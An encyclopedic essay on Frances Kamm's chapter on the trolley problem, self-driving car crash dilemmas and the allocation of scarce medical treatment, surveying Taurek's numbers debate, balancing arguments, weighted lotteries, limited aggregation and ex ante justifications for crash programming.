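# Frances Kamm on self-driving car crashes and the allocation of medical treatment

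## Kamm's chapter and the trolley problem

Frances Myrna Kamm is a moral philosopher at Rutgers University who previously taught at New York University and Harvard. Her 1980 doctoral thesis at MIT was about killing and letting die. Her books on that subject and on medical ethics include the two volumes of *Morality, Mortality* (1993 and 1996), *Intricate Ethics* (2007) and *The Trolley Problem Mysteries* (2015) (Kamm, *Curriculum Vitae*, 2025).

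In autumn 2020, Kamm published a chapter called "The Use and Abuse of the Trolley Problem", whose subtitle lists self-driving cars, medical treatments and the distribution of harm. The trolley problem is named after thought experiments in which a runaway trolley, or tram, will kill several people unless someone diverts it toward fewer. The chapter appeared in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of seventeen essays that S. Matthew Liao edited for Oxford University Press. Much of the collection came out of a 2016 conference at New York University, according to Symons (2025), in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Kamm's chapter comes second, in the part on building ethics into machines, just before an essay by three of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, an online survey about crash dilemmas. She republished it in 2022 as chapter 10 of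 her book *Rights and Their Limits*.

The question in that book's abstract is whether the trolley problem can help determine what rights are at stake when people program self-driving cars or provide medical treatments. Rutgers University's *Frances Kamm Releases New Book Rights and Their Limits* uses similarly cautious wording, referring to "possible implications of the Trolley Problem" for practical issues. Whether the trolley problem has such implications depends on what it is, and Kamm disagrees with many people who write about self-driving cars on that point.

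### Harming and not aiding

Kamm is a nonconsequentialist, and the trolley problem is a problem for nonconsequentialists in particular. Act consequentialists believe that if the survival of more people is the greater good, it is always right to do whatever brings it about. Nonconsequentialists deny this because they think the rightness of an act does not depend only on how good its results are. They can still hold that results matter, as Kamm (2013) points out in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, the first of two lectures she gave at Berkeley.

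It may also depend on the difference between harming and not aiding, that is, between making someone suffer a loss and failing to save them from one. In the standard example of not aiding, a doctor has a small stock of a drug. One patient needs all of it to survive, while five others need only a fifth of it each. She gives it to the five, and the one dies of his illness. Most people think she may do this, though the philosopher John Taurek denied that the numbers alone give her a reason to.

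Now suppose that the five need organs instead. The doctor can save them all by killing a healthy person and using his organs, and he is equal to each of the five in every morally relevant respect. Kamm calls this case Transplant. Five people live and one dies, as with the drug, but the killing seems plainly wrong. Philippa Foot, the British philosopher whose 1967 article started this literature, explained such verdicts by ranking the negative duty not to kill above the positive duty to aid. The doctor breaks no negative duty to the sixth patient when she gives the drug to the five.

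The two cases are an imperfect test, since the doctor in Transplant also uses her victim's body, and someone might object to that more than to the killing. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard offers a more closely matched pair. A poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital quickly. In one version, a boulder blocks the road, and he can clear it in time only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor, who cannot get away. In the other, the boulder is already rolling toward Victor, and Bob could stop it by driving into its path, but he would then reach the hospital too late. Intuitively, he may not push the boulder, but he may drive on. In both versions Victor would lose his life, and Bob could prevent that only by losing his own. Some readers will think Bob may do anything to save his own life. Woollard invites them to imagine his injury as less serious, until they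 reach a point where he may let Victor die but may not kill him.

Kamm describes people's protection against this kind of harm as a side constraint. A side constraint has priority over the greater good, so people may pursue the good only in ways that respect the constraint, whereas a larger benefit can outweigh an ordinary consideration against an act. On one view she mentions, side constraints are individual rights that reflect what we take a person's status to be.

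### What the trolley problem asks

Foot's other famous case is hard to reconcile with this view. The driver of a trolley sees five people on the track ahead and cannot brake. He can steer onto another track, where the trolley will kill one person. Even many nonconsequentialists think he may turn. But then he kills one person to save five, which the doctor in Transplant may not do.

For Kamm, that mismatch is the trolley problem. The task is to explain why turning is permissible when killing in Transplant is not. Saying that the driver should turn gives a verdict on one case but doesn't address the problem. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, likewise uses "problem" to mean explaining apparently conflicting intuitions about two cases, not deciding what to do in either.

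Kamm counts any case with the same structure as a trolley problem, such as redirecting a flood or an unmanned missile from a large city toward a country town. She includes cases where serious injuries are at stake instead of lives. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports the general formulation from Kamm's 2015 book, where she asks why certain people, using certain methods, may kill a smaller number to save a greater number when other people using other methods may not. An answer has to explain why it matters both who does the killing and how they do it.

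The "who" question separates the driver from a bystander. Foot thought that the driver kills the five himself if he carries on. Judith Jarvis Thomson, the American philosopher who gave the trolley problem its name, later supported this with the case of a motorist whose brakes fail when five people are in the street ahead. If he takes his hands off the wheel, he runs them down, and he cannot plausibly say that he merely let them die. The driver is therefore choosing between killing five and killing one, and should kill fewer, whereas the transplant doctor is choosing between letting five die and killing one. On Foot's account, that difference solves the problem.

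Thomson's bystander case undermines Foot's solution. The bystander is standing by a switch, and he neither started the trolley nor drives it. Like the transplant doctor, he must choose between killing one person and letting five die. On Foot's account he must therefore leave the switch alone, yet many people think he may throw it. Kamm suggests that Foot's distinction might still be useful if it explains why the driver could have a duty to turn the trolley while the bystander only has permission.

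In 2008 Thomson changed her mind and decided that the bystander may not turn the trolley. She argued that he cannot decently impose a sacrifice on another person that he would not make himself, and that the person on the side track has no duty to give up his life and has not agreed to. Kamm thinks these arguments would rule out too much. Someone with a spare life preserver may throw it to five drowning people rather than to one, even though he would not have drowned himself to save the five, was not obliged to, and does not have the one's consent. This case parallels that of the scarce drug. Kamm concludes only that if the bystander does wrong, the reason cannot simply be that he imposes a loss that neither he nor his victim would volunteer to bear. She does not offer the case as proof that he may kill, since she agrees with Thomson that killing and letting die differ morally.

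Kamm criticizes both Foot and Thomson on the "how" question. Suppose the driver can stop his trolley only by pressing a button that topples a heavy man from a bridge into its path. Kamm thinks he may not press it, even though he will otherwise kill five people. She also thinks he may not set off a bomb that stops the trolley if a fragment will kill someone nearby. So a person who will otherwise kill five may not use whatever means are available to kill one instead.

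The bomb case also counts against an older solution, the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine forbids people to intend an evil such as a death, even as a means to a greater good, but allows a greater good to outweigh a death that they merely foresee. Using the bomb seems wrong even though nobody needs its victim to die. Foot had made the same objection with a medical case, in which a doctor can save five patients with a gas that will, as a side effect, kill a bystander who cannot be moved. Using the gas also seems wrong, though the doctor does not need the bystander to die.

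Kamm holds that even where turning the trolley is permissible, the person on the side track may resist, and may even send the trolley back. On her view, it can be permissible to harm someone and also permissible for the victim to fight off the harm. This is one reason why "turn the trolley" is a poor summary of the lesson of these cases.

### Use and abuse

In the Berkeley lecture, Kamm answers the common complaint that trolley cases are unrealistic by saying that they have to be. Philosophers design them, as scientists design experiments, so that one theory permits an act that a rival theory forbids. Intuitions about the act then count for or against the theories. This is why everyone on the tracks is equal in morally relevant respects and there is no third option. Looking for a third option is good practice in real life, but it would not help anyone decide between the theories.

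According to Nyholm, Kamm objects in the 2020 chapter that many of the car dilemmas philosophers and psychologists compare to the trolley problem do not address what people studying that problem were investigating. One of their central questions was what a bystander should consider when everyone under threat is equally innocent and he can save some people only by killing others. In a vignette where a car must hit either three grandfathers or four toddlers, the victims differ in age and number, but the car kills by running people over either way. Answering this vignette's question therefore does not help explain the contrast between turning a trolley and cutting up a patient.

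Nyholm also reports that the people in trolley cases do not differ in whether they are at fault for being in danger, whereas people on a real road may. Kamm thinks that those who bear more responsibility for the danger may be more liable to harm. Trolley cases deliberately leave this out, so a designer who used them as a model for traffic would overlook it. Symons similarly describes the chapter as separating the trolley scenarios' original role in moral philosophy from their role in questions of legal liability, risk and responsible design.

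This dispute is partly about what "trolley problem" means. Woollard distinguishes three meanings: what to do in the famous case, why turning the trolley is permissible when so much other killing is not, and, most broadly, any use of idealised cases to find out which features matter morally. Woollard adopts the broad meaning, under which the grandfathers and toddlers qualify. As Lillehammer notes in *The Trolley Problem*, the legal scholar Barbara Fried also applies the term to problems that may lack the structure Kamm requires. Writers who use the term in either of these ways are setting Kamm's problem aside rather than misunderstanding it.

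The rest of her complaint holds whatever we call the problem. Suppose an engineer reasons that since people would turn the trolley, a car should swerve toward the smaller group. Until the engineer can explain why turning the trolley is permissible, we can't tell whether swerving is like turning the trolley or like the bomb case. Genuine trolley cases can involve cars. Thomson's motorist is in one, and Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance as early as 1996. Lawlor gives a version of the problem that has the right form, asking how someone could justify claiming that automated vehicles should not swerve while accepting that we should divert the trolley in an apparently similar case.

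### What "medical treatments" covers

The phrase in Kamm's subtitle could refer to scarce treatments, like the drug that will save either one patient or five. It could also refer to treatments that harm some people while saving others, like Foot's gas, or to both kinds. The published summaries of the chapter do not specify which. The book's abstract and the notice from Rutgers University refer to the topic only as "providing medical treatments", and Nyholm's account of the chapter covers only the cars.

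The chapter is more likely to be about harmful treatments than scarce ones. Its subtitle includes "the Distribution of Harm", and in the 2022 book it is part of a discussion of the limits of the right not to be harmed. The bookseller Schweitzer Online's listing of the 2020 collection also has "Innocent Threats" where the printed title has "Medical Treatments". An innocent threat is a person who endangers others through no fault of their own. If the listing preserves an earlier title, Kamm was probably first concerned with harm rather than shortage, but that is a guess based on two words.

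Kamm has long written about the allocation of scarce treatment. The first volume of *Morality, Mortality* is subtitled *Death and Whom to Save From It*, and she was still publishing on the allocation of scarce resources in 2023. Those works are the safe source for her views on the subject. Anyone who applies them to cars is reconstructing what she might say and should not present the result as the argument of the 2020 chapter.

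The ambiguity matters because the same numbers should be reasoned about differently in the two kinds of treatment. A doctor who gives a scarce drug to five patients fails to save a sixth, and if numbers count at all, she can plausibly choose on that basis. But releasing the gas kills someone who would otherwise have lived, and Foot and Kamm think that saving five lives does not make this permissible.

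## Whether the number of people saved should count

Kamm thinks a doctor has a reason to give the scarce drug to five patients instead of one. The constraint against killing doesn't rule out this choice, but it doesn't by itself give the doctor a reason to make it. In *Frances Kamm*, an interview by Voorhoeve (2009), Kamm says that someone who can protect either one person or five others from the same violation of their rights, without mistreating anyone, should protect the five. She adds that her view of constraints "has nothing to do with a refusal to count numbers".

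In a 1985 article, the first volume of *Morality, Mortality* (1993) and later papers, Kamm argued, largely in reply to Taurek, that the number of people saved should count. The published summaries of the 2020 chapter do not show whether she discusses him there.

### Taurek's case against counting

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, takes up Foot's drug case and rejects the usual view that the doctor should save the five because five deaths are worse than one. He asks whom they are worse for. If the five die, that is worse for each of them, and if the single patient, whom Taurek calls David, dies, that is worse for David. None of the five would lose more than David would, and none would lose more because four others die too. Taurek can find no impersonal point of view from which the five deaths are simply worse.

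He contrasts people with objects. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects and he could save either one or the other five, he would save the five, because together they are worth five times as much to him. But he cares about a person's death because of what that person loses, and nobody suffers the sum of five people's losses. Similarly, he says, many people's minor headaches never add up to anyone having a migraine.

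Taurek also argues from a case in which the drug's owner is David's friend. Many people think the owner may give it all to David. But if the owner had promised it to the five, merely liking David would not release him from the promise. Taurek infers that if liking David is enough to make saving him permissible, there was never a duty to save the five.

A critic can reply that people may give some priority to themselves and their friends, and that this shows little about a rescuer who has no ties to any of the six. Taurek answers that if David may favor himself, anyone else may take David's side. A man may keep his own arm rather than lose it to save a stranger's life. Taurek accepts that, on his principle, a third party may therefore save the man's arm and let the stranger die.

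If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would toss a coin to give each of them a 50 percent chance, and he would still toss it if there were fifty people on one side. Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, describes the coin toss as a rule that Taurek thinks we should follow. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, points out that Taurek says only that he would toss a coin. Taurek concludes that a rescuer may save either group. On Muñoz's reading, the rescuer still may not save just one of the five when he could save all five with no further burden on anyone.

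### Kamm's argument from worse outcomes

One of Kamm's replies is meant to show that more deaths are worse without adding anybody's loss to anybody else's. Suppose A, B and C will all die without the drug, and there is enough for A alone or for both B and C. Muñoz sets out the argument in terms of which rescue is better. In terms of deaths, it runs as follows:

1. It is worse if B and C die than if B alone dies, because it is worse for C and no better for anyone else.
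2. B's death is as bad as A's.
3. If two outcomes are equally bad, anything worse than one of them is also worse than the other.
4. So it is worse if B and C die than if A dies.

Kamm credits much of this argument to the philosopher David Wasserman. Taurek does not object to the first step, since C's death on top of B's is a pure loss. Muñoz thinks Taurek should reject the second. That step needs the deaths of A and B to be equally bad in the sense that swapping one for the other makes no moral difference. Taurek can agree that A matters as much as B but deny this, because each death is a loss to a different person.

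Muñoz suggests that Taurek should call the two deaths "on a par", a term he takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two things are on a par when they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Someone torn between two very different jobs may remain torn after one employer adds a small bonus. If the jobs had been exactly equal, the bonus would have settled the choice. Likewise, adding C's death to B's need not make the pair of deaths worse than A's.

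Kamm's later work makes this reply harder for her to dismiss. Muñoz quotes her as saying that calling different people's lives on a par "seems to be a specific denial that moral equals are substitutable". She also notes that items on a par sometimes behave like equals. For example, saving one person's arm may be on a par with saving another's, and both are less important than saving a third person's life. That is true, but it doesn't show that B's death can always be substituted for A's. The argument works for people who already treat lives as interchangeable when ranking outcomes, which Taurek does not.

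Even if we accept that it would be worse for B and C to die than for A to die, it does not follow that the doctor should save B and C. Preventing the worse outcome can be wrong, as in Transplant, where it requires killing someone. Nobody would kill A here, but A might have a claim to a fair chance of the drug. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, thinks that numbers count but that the value of tossing a coin can sometimes outweigh them, for instance when one group has 1,000,000 people and the other 1,000,001. Kamm therefore also has to show that saving the larger group is fair to the person left out.

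### Balancing claims one by one

Her balancing argument is supposed to do that. The doctor sets A's claim against B's, and because they are equally strong, they offset each other. Nothing offsets C's claim, so it decides the matter, and the doctor should save B and C. Kamm thinks this treats everyone equally. A's claim has counted for as much as any single claim could, whereas a doctor who felt free to save A regardless would be acting as if C were not there.

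The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon made a similar argument in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), in a passage that Doggett (2009) quotes at length in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*. If only A is in danger, the rescuer must save A. If B is also in danger and the rescuer cannot save both, B's claim changes what he must do, and he may save either. If C is then in danger alongside B and the rescuer may still save either side, C can complain that her life has made no difference. Scanlon concludes that her claim must at least be able to break the tie.

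Scanlon holds that this argument avoids aggregation, which means adding up different people's losses or gains to decide between options. This matters to him because, in his theory, only an individual's own reasons can count against a moral principle, so B and C cannot pool their complaints. Otsuka objects that the argument pools them implicitly. He argues that C's claim alone would only tie with A's, and that it breaks the tie because B's claim is already on the same side, so B's and C's claims together defeat A's.

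Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, answers that we can find out which of two groups is larger either by counting both or by pairing off their members and seeing which group has someone left over. A host can discover that he has too few chairs by seating his guests, without counting either. Balancing works by pairing, so nobody has to add up the losses. Steuwer adds that a balanced claim keeps some moral force. In 1985 Kamm had described claims as canceling each other, but by 1993 she had decided that this was misleading.

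Steuwer is right that balancing requires no sum, but that only partly answers Otsuka. C's claim can decide the matter only while B's balances A's, so the outcome still depends on B's and C's claims together. Whether to call that aggregation is partly a question of definition. This joint dependence is a more serious problem for Scanlon, whose theory excludes combined complaints, than for Kamm, who does not share that theory. In *Aggregation and Two Moral Methods*, Kamm (2005) discussed Otsuka's criticism and examined the different conceptions of pairwise comparison behind these arguments. Pairwise comparison means comparing what one person stands to lose with what one other person does.

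Doggett attacks a different step, the claim that C makes no difference on a view like Taurek's. Once C is in danger, the rescuer may save her, and if he saves B he must save her too. A and B each make the same kind of difference. Doggett also imagines the patients on two islands, with a fourth person, D, joining B and C. On Kamm's view the rescuer already had to go to that island, so D doesn't change his destination. But he now has to take her into the boat, so Kamm's view doesn't ignore her.

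Muñoz reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the two views with voting rules. Kamm's view resembles majority rule, where everyone has one vote, and Taurek's resembles unanimity rule, where everyone has a veto. Both rules treat voters equally, but only majority rule lets one additional vote break any tie. Kamm's view depends on this tie-breaking feature, which does not follow from treating people equally. Muñoz finds Taurek's view almost incredible but suspects that no argument from neutral premises can refute it.

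In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka tries to refute it in another way. Otsuka imagines a rescuer with three pills and four people who are paralyzed in all their limbs. One pill restores both arms to any of the first three people, and further pills do nothing more for them. The fourth person regains one limb with each pill. Suppose the rescuer refuses to add up different people's gains but always favors whoever has more to gain. She would rather give any one pill to one of the first three, who regains two limbs, than to the fourth person, who regains one. So she prefers giving the fourth person no pills to giving him one, one to two, and two to three. But when she compares giving him all three with giving him none, he stands to regain three limbs and nobody else more than two, so she prefers giving him all three. Her preferences are circular, so she cannot settle on any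 option.

Otsuka notes that a skeptic could avoid the argument by giving up the duty to favor the person with more at stake. Taurek mostly does this. He thinks a rescuer may save one stranger's arm rather than another's life, although he allows that some differences in loss would be too large to ignore. The argument therefore has more force against people who find Taurek's view of numbers attractive but think anyone choosing between an arm and a life must save the life.

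### Coin tosses and weighted lotteries

Besides saving the five or tossing a coin, the doctor could hold a lottery weighted by group size. This is equivalent to giving each of the six patients one ticket, drawing a winner, and saving the winner and everyone who can be saved with them. Its defenders include Jens Timmermann and Reich, whose *On Giving a Chance to Minorities* mentions self-driving cars as one reason to care about the question. The table compares the procedures for one patient against five. Expected deaths are the average number of deaths if the same choice came up many times.

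| Procedure | Chance of survival for the one | Chance for each of the five | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| Hold a lottery weighted 5 to 1 | about 17% | about 83% | about 1.67 |

With the coin, one person dies half the time and five die the other half, for an average of three deaths. With the lottery, one person dies five times out of six and five die one time out of six, for an average of 10/6.

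The difference in expected deaths between the coin and the lottery grows with the size of the group. If *n* people are on one side and one is on the other, the coin leads to (*n* + 1)/2 expected deaths and the lottery to 2*n*/(*n* + 1). In Taurek's case of fifty against one, the coin leads to 25.5 expected deaths and the lottery to just under 2. However large the group is, the lottery adds less than one expected death compared with saving the group outright. Someone who thinks the single person should have some chance can therefore provide one with far fewer expected deaths by using the lottery instead of the coin. But that chance shrinks as the group grows, and against fifty it is about 2 percent.

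Kamm and Scanlon reject weighted lotteries too. Scanlon grants that the lottery gives weight to everyone's presence, but he thinks C's need is a reason to save her, not a reason to adjust her odds of being saved. Once the rescuer has fully considered everyone's claim, Scanlon sees no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck", in a phrase Doggett quotes. This will satisfy people who think that A is owed only full consideration, but those who think that A is owed a real chance of living will point out that Kamm's procedure gives A none. Steuwer agrees with Kamm about what to do, but concedes that the lottery undermines one argument for doing it, because breaking ties is not the only way to respect the additional person.

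Taurek does allow numbers to matter indirectly. He imagines a Coast Guard captain who can evacuate either a large group at the north end of a volcanic island or a small one at the south end. The captain may well have a duty to go north, but for Taurek that duty would come from ex ante agreement, meaning consent to a rule before anyone knows whom it will benefit or harm. The islanders share the ship, and if none of them knows where he will be when the volcano erupts, a rule of saving the most people gives everyone the best chance of survival. Similarly, if each of the six patients is equally likely to be the one who needs the whole dose, each has an 83 percent chance of survival under a rule of saving the five, about 72 percent under the weighted lottery and 50 percent under the coin toss.

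Taurek adds that this justification often fails. If a minority already live in the south, they know the rule will work against them. They might still agree to it because they have little bargaining power, but the rule would not give their interests equal weight.

### Sore throats and limited aggregation

The balancing argument has an awkward result if every claim counts, however small. Suppose the doctor can either save A's life, or save B's life and also cure C's sore throat. A's claim offsets B's, so C's sore throat would decide who lives. Kamm thinks the doctor should toss a coin instead. In *How to Count Sore Throats*, Léa Bourguignon and Mossé argue that letting the sore throat break the tie would take away the 50 percent chance of living that A would have had without it, and that no number of sore throats could outweigh that loss.

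Bourguignon and Mossé use the same test to explain another of Kamm's judgments. She thinks that saving someone from paralysis in one leg can break a tie between two lives, even though no number of such paralyses could outweigh a life. This is consistent if saving a leg can compete with a half chance of life but not with a certainty of it. They present this account as an explanation of the judgment about sore throats, not as an argument for it. They also discuss a complication that Kamm had anticipated. If the doctor could save only one of a vast number of people, each would have a tiny chance in a fair draw, and a sore throat might then be enough to decide whom to save.

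Kamm also holds that the doctor should save one young person's life rather than cure any number of sore throats. Voorhoeve sets out her reasoning in *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do*. She argues that anyone who is otherwise fine has a duty to put up with a sore throat to save a stranger's life. So if we compare the dying person with each sufferer in turn, every sufferer should agree that the life comes first, however many there are.

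But many people also think that a rescuer may save a large number of people from a serious injury, such as full-body paralysis, rather than save one life. Limited aggregation is meant to fit both judgments. On this view, many smaller losses can together outweigh a larger one only if each is serious enough compared with it. Philosophers call a smaller loss that is serious enough "relevant" to the larger one.

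Kamm and Voorhoeve disagree about how serious a loss must be to be relevant to a death. Voorhoeve proposes that a loss is relevant if the person facing it could permissibly avoid it rather than save a stranger's life. Nobody has to become paraplegic to save a stranger, so in his view enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. In *Intricate Ethics*, Kamm said that even 10,000 cases would not. Voorhoeve finds it absurd to expect a public health service to follow her view.

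In *Bioethical Prescriptions* (2015), a response to critics of her book of that name, Kamm replies that she had considered Voorhoeve's principle in 1993 and argued against it. She grants that losing several fingers may be more than anyone has a duty to suffer for a stranger, but argues that an impartial allocator should not weigh the loss as the person facing it would. The same argument would block Taurek's inference that because David may favor himself, a third party may take David's side. But it doesn't make her verdict on the 10,000 any easier to believe, and Voorhoeve's threshold is more plausible in that case.

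In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) argues that the view fails when people in the same group face different losses, an objection that applies wherever the threshold lies. Suppose a rescuer can save either a hundred people from losing an arm or ten thousand people from losing a finger. Assume that the fingers together outweigh the arms, that a hundred arms outweigh one life, and that fingers are relevant to arms but not to lives. She should save the ten thousand. Now suppose their group also includes one person who will otherwise die. If a loss has to be relevant to the most serious loss anyone faces, the fingers no longer count, and the hundred arms outweigh the one life. The rescuer should then save the hundred instead, even though the only change is that the other group has one more person to save.

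She could avoid this by comparing each loss only with the most serious loss on the other side. But then a lost finger might count on one side and not on the other, which would give equal losses unequal weight.

Steuwer's reply is the most promising. The rescuer balances claims against each other, starting with the strongest, and weighs a claim only against claims to which it is relevant. Anyone with a strong claim can also veto counting losses that are trivial next to hers, but only if counting them would keep her from being rescued. In the example, the dying person belongs to the same group as the people who would lose fingers. Counting the fingers helps her, so she has no veto, and adding her to the group cannot weaken the case for saving it. In the sore-throat case, A can veto counting C's sore throat, so the tie between A and B remains.

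Bourguignon and Mossé give independent support to something like this veto. They consider a choice between one person facing death and 1,001 people facing mild illness, with ten severely ill people then added to each side. Some theorists would now save the group with the mild illnesses, because they think enough mild illnesses can outweigh the severe ones. But if the claims are otherwise evenly matched, a single mild illness would decide the case, and the dying person would lose a half chance of life. Anyone who would toss a coin in the sore throat case has reason to reject that result. Steuwer defends his own view only for choices about whom to save from harm, and leaves aside choices that involve harming people.

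## How far a crash resembles a shortage of medicine

Suppose that a self-driving car cannot stop in time and will hit either one pedestrian or five. Someone who agrees with Kamm about the scarce drug might reason like this:

1. In an unavoidable crash, as in a shortage of medicine, someone will die whatever anyone does.
2. The people at risk have equally strong claims, since they all stand to lose their lives and none of them matters more than another.
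3. When someone will die whatever anyone does and the claims are equally strong, the same principle should decide who lives.
4. A doctor should give the drug to the five, so the car should spare the five.

Shortages of medical treatment do occur. Schuster mentions that during the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors in countries such as Italy and France had to decide which patients got an intensive care bed with a ventilator. Philosophers disagree about whether cars will face comparable choices. Nyholm reports Johannes Himmelreich's objection that a car moving too fast to avoid a crash is also moving too fast to make a meaningful choice. Rebecca Davnall adds that a car in working order should brake hard, because that is always safer than swerving. Geoff Keeling replies that these cases are idealizations, like the ideal gas law in physics, and can clarify our priorities even if they never happen. This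 is a fair defence of the first premise, but an engineer will also need to know how likely each injury is, which trolley cases leave out.

### Kamm's ambulance

The second premise is much harder to defend. The patient who goes without the drug dies of his illness, and the doctor has failed to aid him. A healthy pedestrian dies because the car hit her. Their losses may be equal, but nonconsequentialists who distinguish harming from not aiding think the pedestrian has the stronger complaint.

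An ambulance is a good test case because its crew can either fail to aid someone or run him over. Suppose it is carrying five patients who will die unless they reach hospital soon. In one version, a sixth person lies injured beside the road, and the crew drive past because the five would die if they stopped. Here the scarce resource is time instead of a drug, and the crew do nothing worse than the doctor does. In the other version, the sixth person is unhurt but trapped in the road, and the crew kill him by driving over him, although five people live and one dies in both versions.

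In the second volume of *Morality, Mortality* (1996), Kamm considered an ambulance that somebody has to program beforehand. As Nyholm describes the case, the programmer can make it either always put speed first, even if it will crash into pedestrians, or never do so. Kamm asked whether anyone could ever justify the first setting. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, cite a later variation by the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill. A community fits its ambulances with an AI braking system that nobody can override and that will not stop for a pedestrian when stopping would cause more deaths on board. Mogensen and MacAskill think installing it would intuitively be wrong.

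In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, Woollard adapts Kamm's case. A self-driving car is taking one injured passenger to hospital along a very narrow road when it comes to a trapped pedestrian and cannot swerve. If it stops, the passenger will die, and if it carries on, it will kill the pedestrian. Woollard thinks the car should have to stop, as a human driver would.

Numbers cannot explain this verdict, since there is only one person on each side. If a doctor had one dose and two patients who needed it, Kamm's balancing argument would leave a tie, and a coin toss would be a fair way to break it. Hardly anyone would want the car to toss a coin. The pedestrian's claim not to be run over must therefore be stronger than the passenger's claim to reach hospital, even though each would lose their life if their claim were not met.

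Kamm's own theory gives the same result. Her Principle of Permissible Harm, which she also set out in 1996, distinguishes between two ways in which saving people can kill someone else. When a trolley turns away from five people, their being safe from it is the same thing as its moving away, not a further effect. A bomb that stops the trolley is a separate cause of the five's survival. The principle allows the turning trolley to kill one person as a side effect but does not allow the bomb to. An ambulance's journey saves its patients by bringing them to doctors, so it is a cause of their survival, like the bomb, and the ambulance may not run anyone over on the way. This application of the principle is a reconstruction, but it needs no extra assumptions.

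Nyholm says Kamm now sees important differences between what interested her about the ambulance and the ethics of real self-driving cars. The main difference he reports is liability to harm, since a pedestrian on a real road might not be as blameless as the patients.

### Agreeing to a program in advance

Perhaps people could justify programming an ambulance never to stop by agreeing to it before they know who will be a patient and who will be in the road. If six people are equally likely to be in any of the six positions, each has a five in six chance of survival under this program, but a one in six chance if the ambulance always stops. A rule of giving the scarce drug to the five would also give each person a five in six chance, so the ambulance and the drug would be morally alike if only the odds mattered.

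Kamm denies that only people's chances of survival matter. In *The Trolley Problem and Aggression*, Kamm (2016) replies to the philosopher Guido Pincione, who asked whether the trolley problem undermines a libertarian argument against redistributive taxes. Pincione proposed that a bystander may turn the trolley if doing so is in everyone's interest ex ante, because it maximizes each person's chance of survival, and if it causes the death in a way that Kamm's principle allows.

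Kamm accepts that the ex ante perspective offers one way to argue that there is a reason to save more people. She says this might directly imply that we should save five people rather than one when we can't save them all. But killing someone raises an additional problem, which is why Pincione needs the second condition. The scarce drug case doesn't have to meet that condition, but the ambulance case does and, if the reconstruction above is right, fails to.

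She also doubts that meeting both conditions is enough. Suppose a trolley is about to kill eight people. We can turn it toward one other person, or onto an empty road, where it will block the only route by which we could save five more people from a different threat. Turning it toward the one person would lead to four fewer deaths, so everyone might prefer that policy in advance, and the death would come about in the permitted way. Kamm still thinks we should block the road and let the five die. In her view, we may sometimes redirect a threat away from people by turning it on someone else, but we may not kill someone to preserve a means of saving people, such as an open road. This distinction also counts against the ambulance, which kills the pedestrian to keep its patients' route to hospital open.

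The ex ante argument also proves too much. In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, Hübner and White (2018) criticize an attempt to derive a rule of minimizing harm from the rational self-interest of people who don't know their place in a future accident. They object that it overlooks the difference between people already involved in an impending crash and people who are not. Francis and Karhu report that Hübner and White also point out that, under certain conditions, it would be in everyone's interest ex ante to program a machine to select healthy people and kill them for their organs. Anyone who rejects that program needs a reason other than ex ante interests.

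Francis and Karhu still think that programming in advance can make a moral difference. In their example, a machine is treating three unconscious patients for a disease that will soon take one of three equally likely forms. Each form would spare one patient and kill the other two. A drug would reverse this by killing the patient who would have survived and curing the others, and the machine must give it to all three or to none. Once a doctor knows which form the disease has taken, giving the drug means killing a particular healthy patient to save two, and most people would object. Beforehand, though, deciding to give it cuts each patient's risk of death from two thirds to one third. Francis and Karhu conclude that a programmer may set the machine to give the drug even though a fully informed doctor may not give it.

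Their best argument divides the drug into three doses, each of which affects only the patient who receives it. Giving one patient, Ali, his dose halves his risk of death and does nothing to the others. The dose is like an operation that has a one in three chance of killing him but cures a cancer that has a two in three chance of killing him. If each dose is permissible by itself, it seems permissible to give all three. This reasoning does not extend to the ambulance. The dose that may kill Ali is his own treatment, whereas the pedestrian dies in the course of other people's treatment. Nor could anyone divide the ambulance's program into parts that each affect one person.

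The philosopher Johann Frick would reject both programs. He proposes that a multi-stage procedure is permissible only if every action it requires, by a person or by a machine acting in a person's place, is justifiable to everyone when it is taken. Nobody could give the pedestrian in front of the ambulance a justification for its failure to stop. Francis and Karhu reply that machines are not agents, so once we have assessed the human decisions to program and deploy a machine, there is nothing left to justify. Even if they are right, Kamm can still object to the ambulance, because they claim only that ex ante interests provide some justification for a program.

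### Three kinds of crash

The argument from shortage is more plausible for some crashes than for others. Suppose a car comes over a hill too fast to stop, and people are spread across the whole width of the road, one on the left and five on the right. The car will hit someone whichever way it goes. All six have the same kind of claim not to be run over, and all are in danger before the car turns. This crash comes closest to a case of scarce treatment. The constraint against harming protects both sides equally, so it cannot determine which way the car should go, and the balancing argument can start from claims that are alike.

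Even here, the person who dies has a complaint that the sixth patient lacks. Kamm borrows Thomson's distinction between violating a right, which is unjustified, and infringing one, which is justified but still goes against what the person had a right to. The doctor who gives the drug to five patients infringes nobody's right, but Kamm thinks that someone who permissibly turns a trolley infringes the right of the person it hits. If the same is true of a car, its makers or owners may owe something to the victim's family even when the car took the better course.

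In another kind of crash, the car is heading for five people and could turn toward one who is currently safe. If carrying on would count as killing the five, all six again have claims against being killed, as in Foot's case of the trolley driver. If whoever controls the car is more like a bystander, the five have only a claim to be saved. Kamm does not think this difference settles what is permissible. She argues that how the one person would die matters most. She imagines a driver who is thrown from his trolley and lands beside a switch. Because he started the trolley, he will have killed the five if he leaves the switch alone, but he still may not save them by toppling a heavy man into its path.

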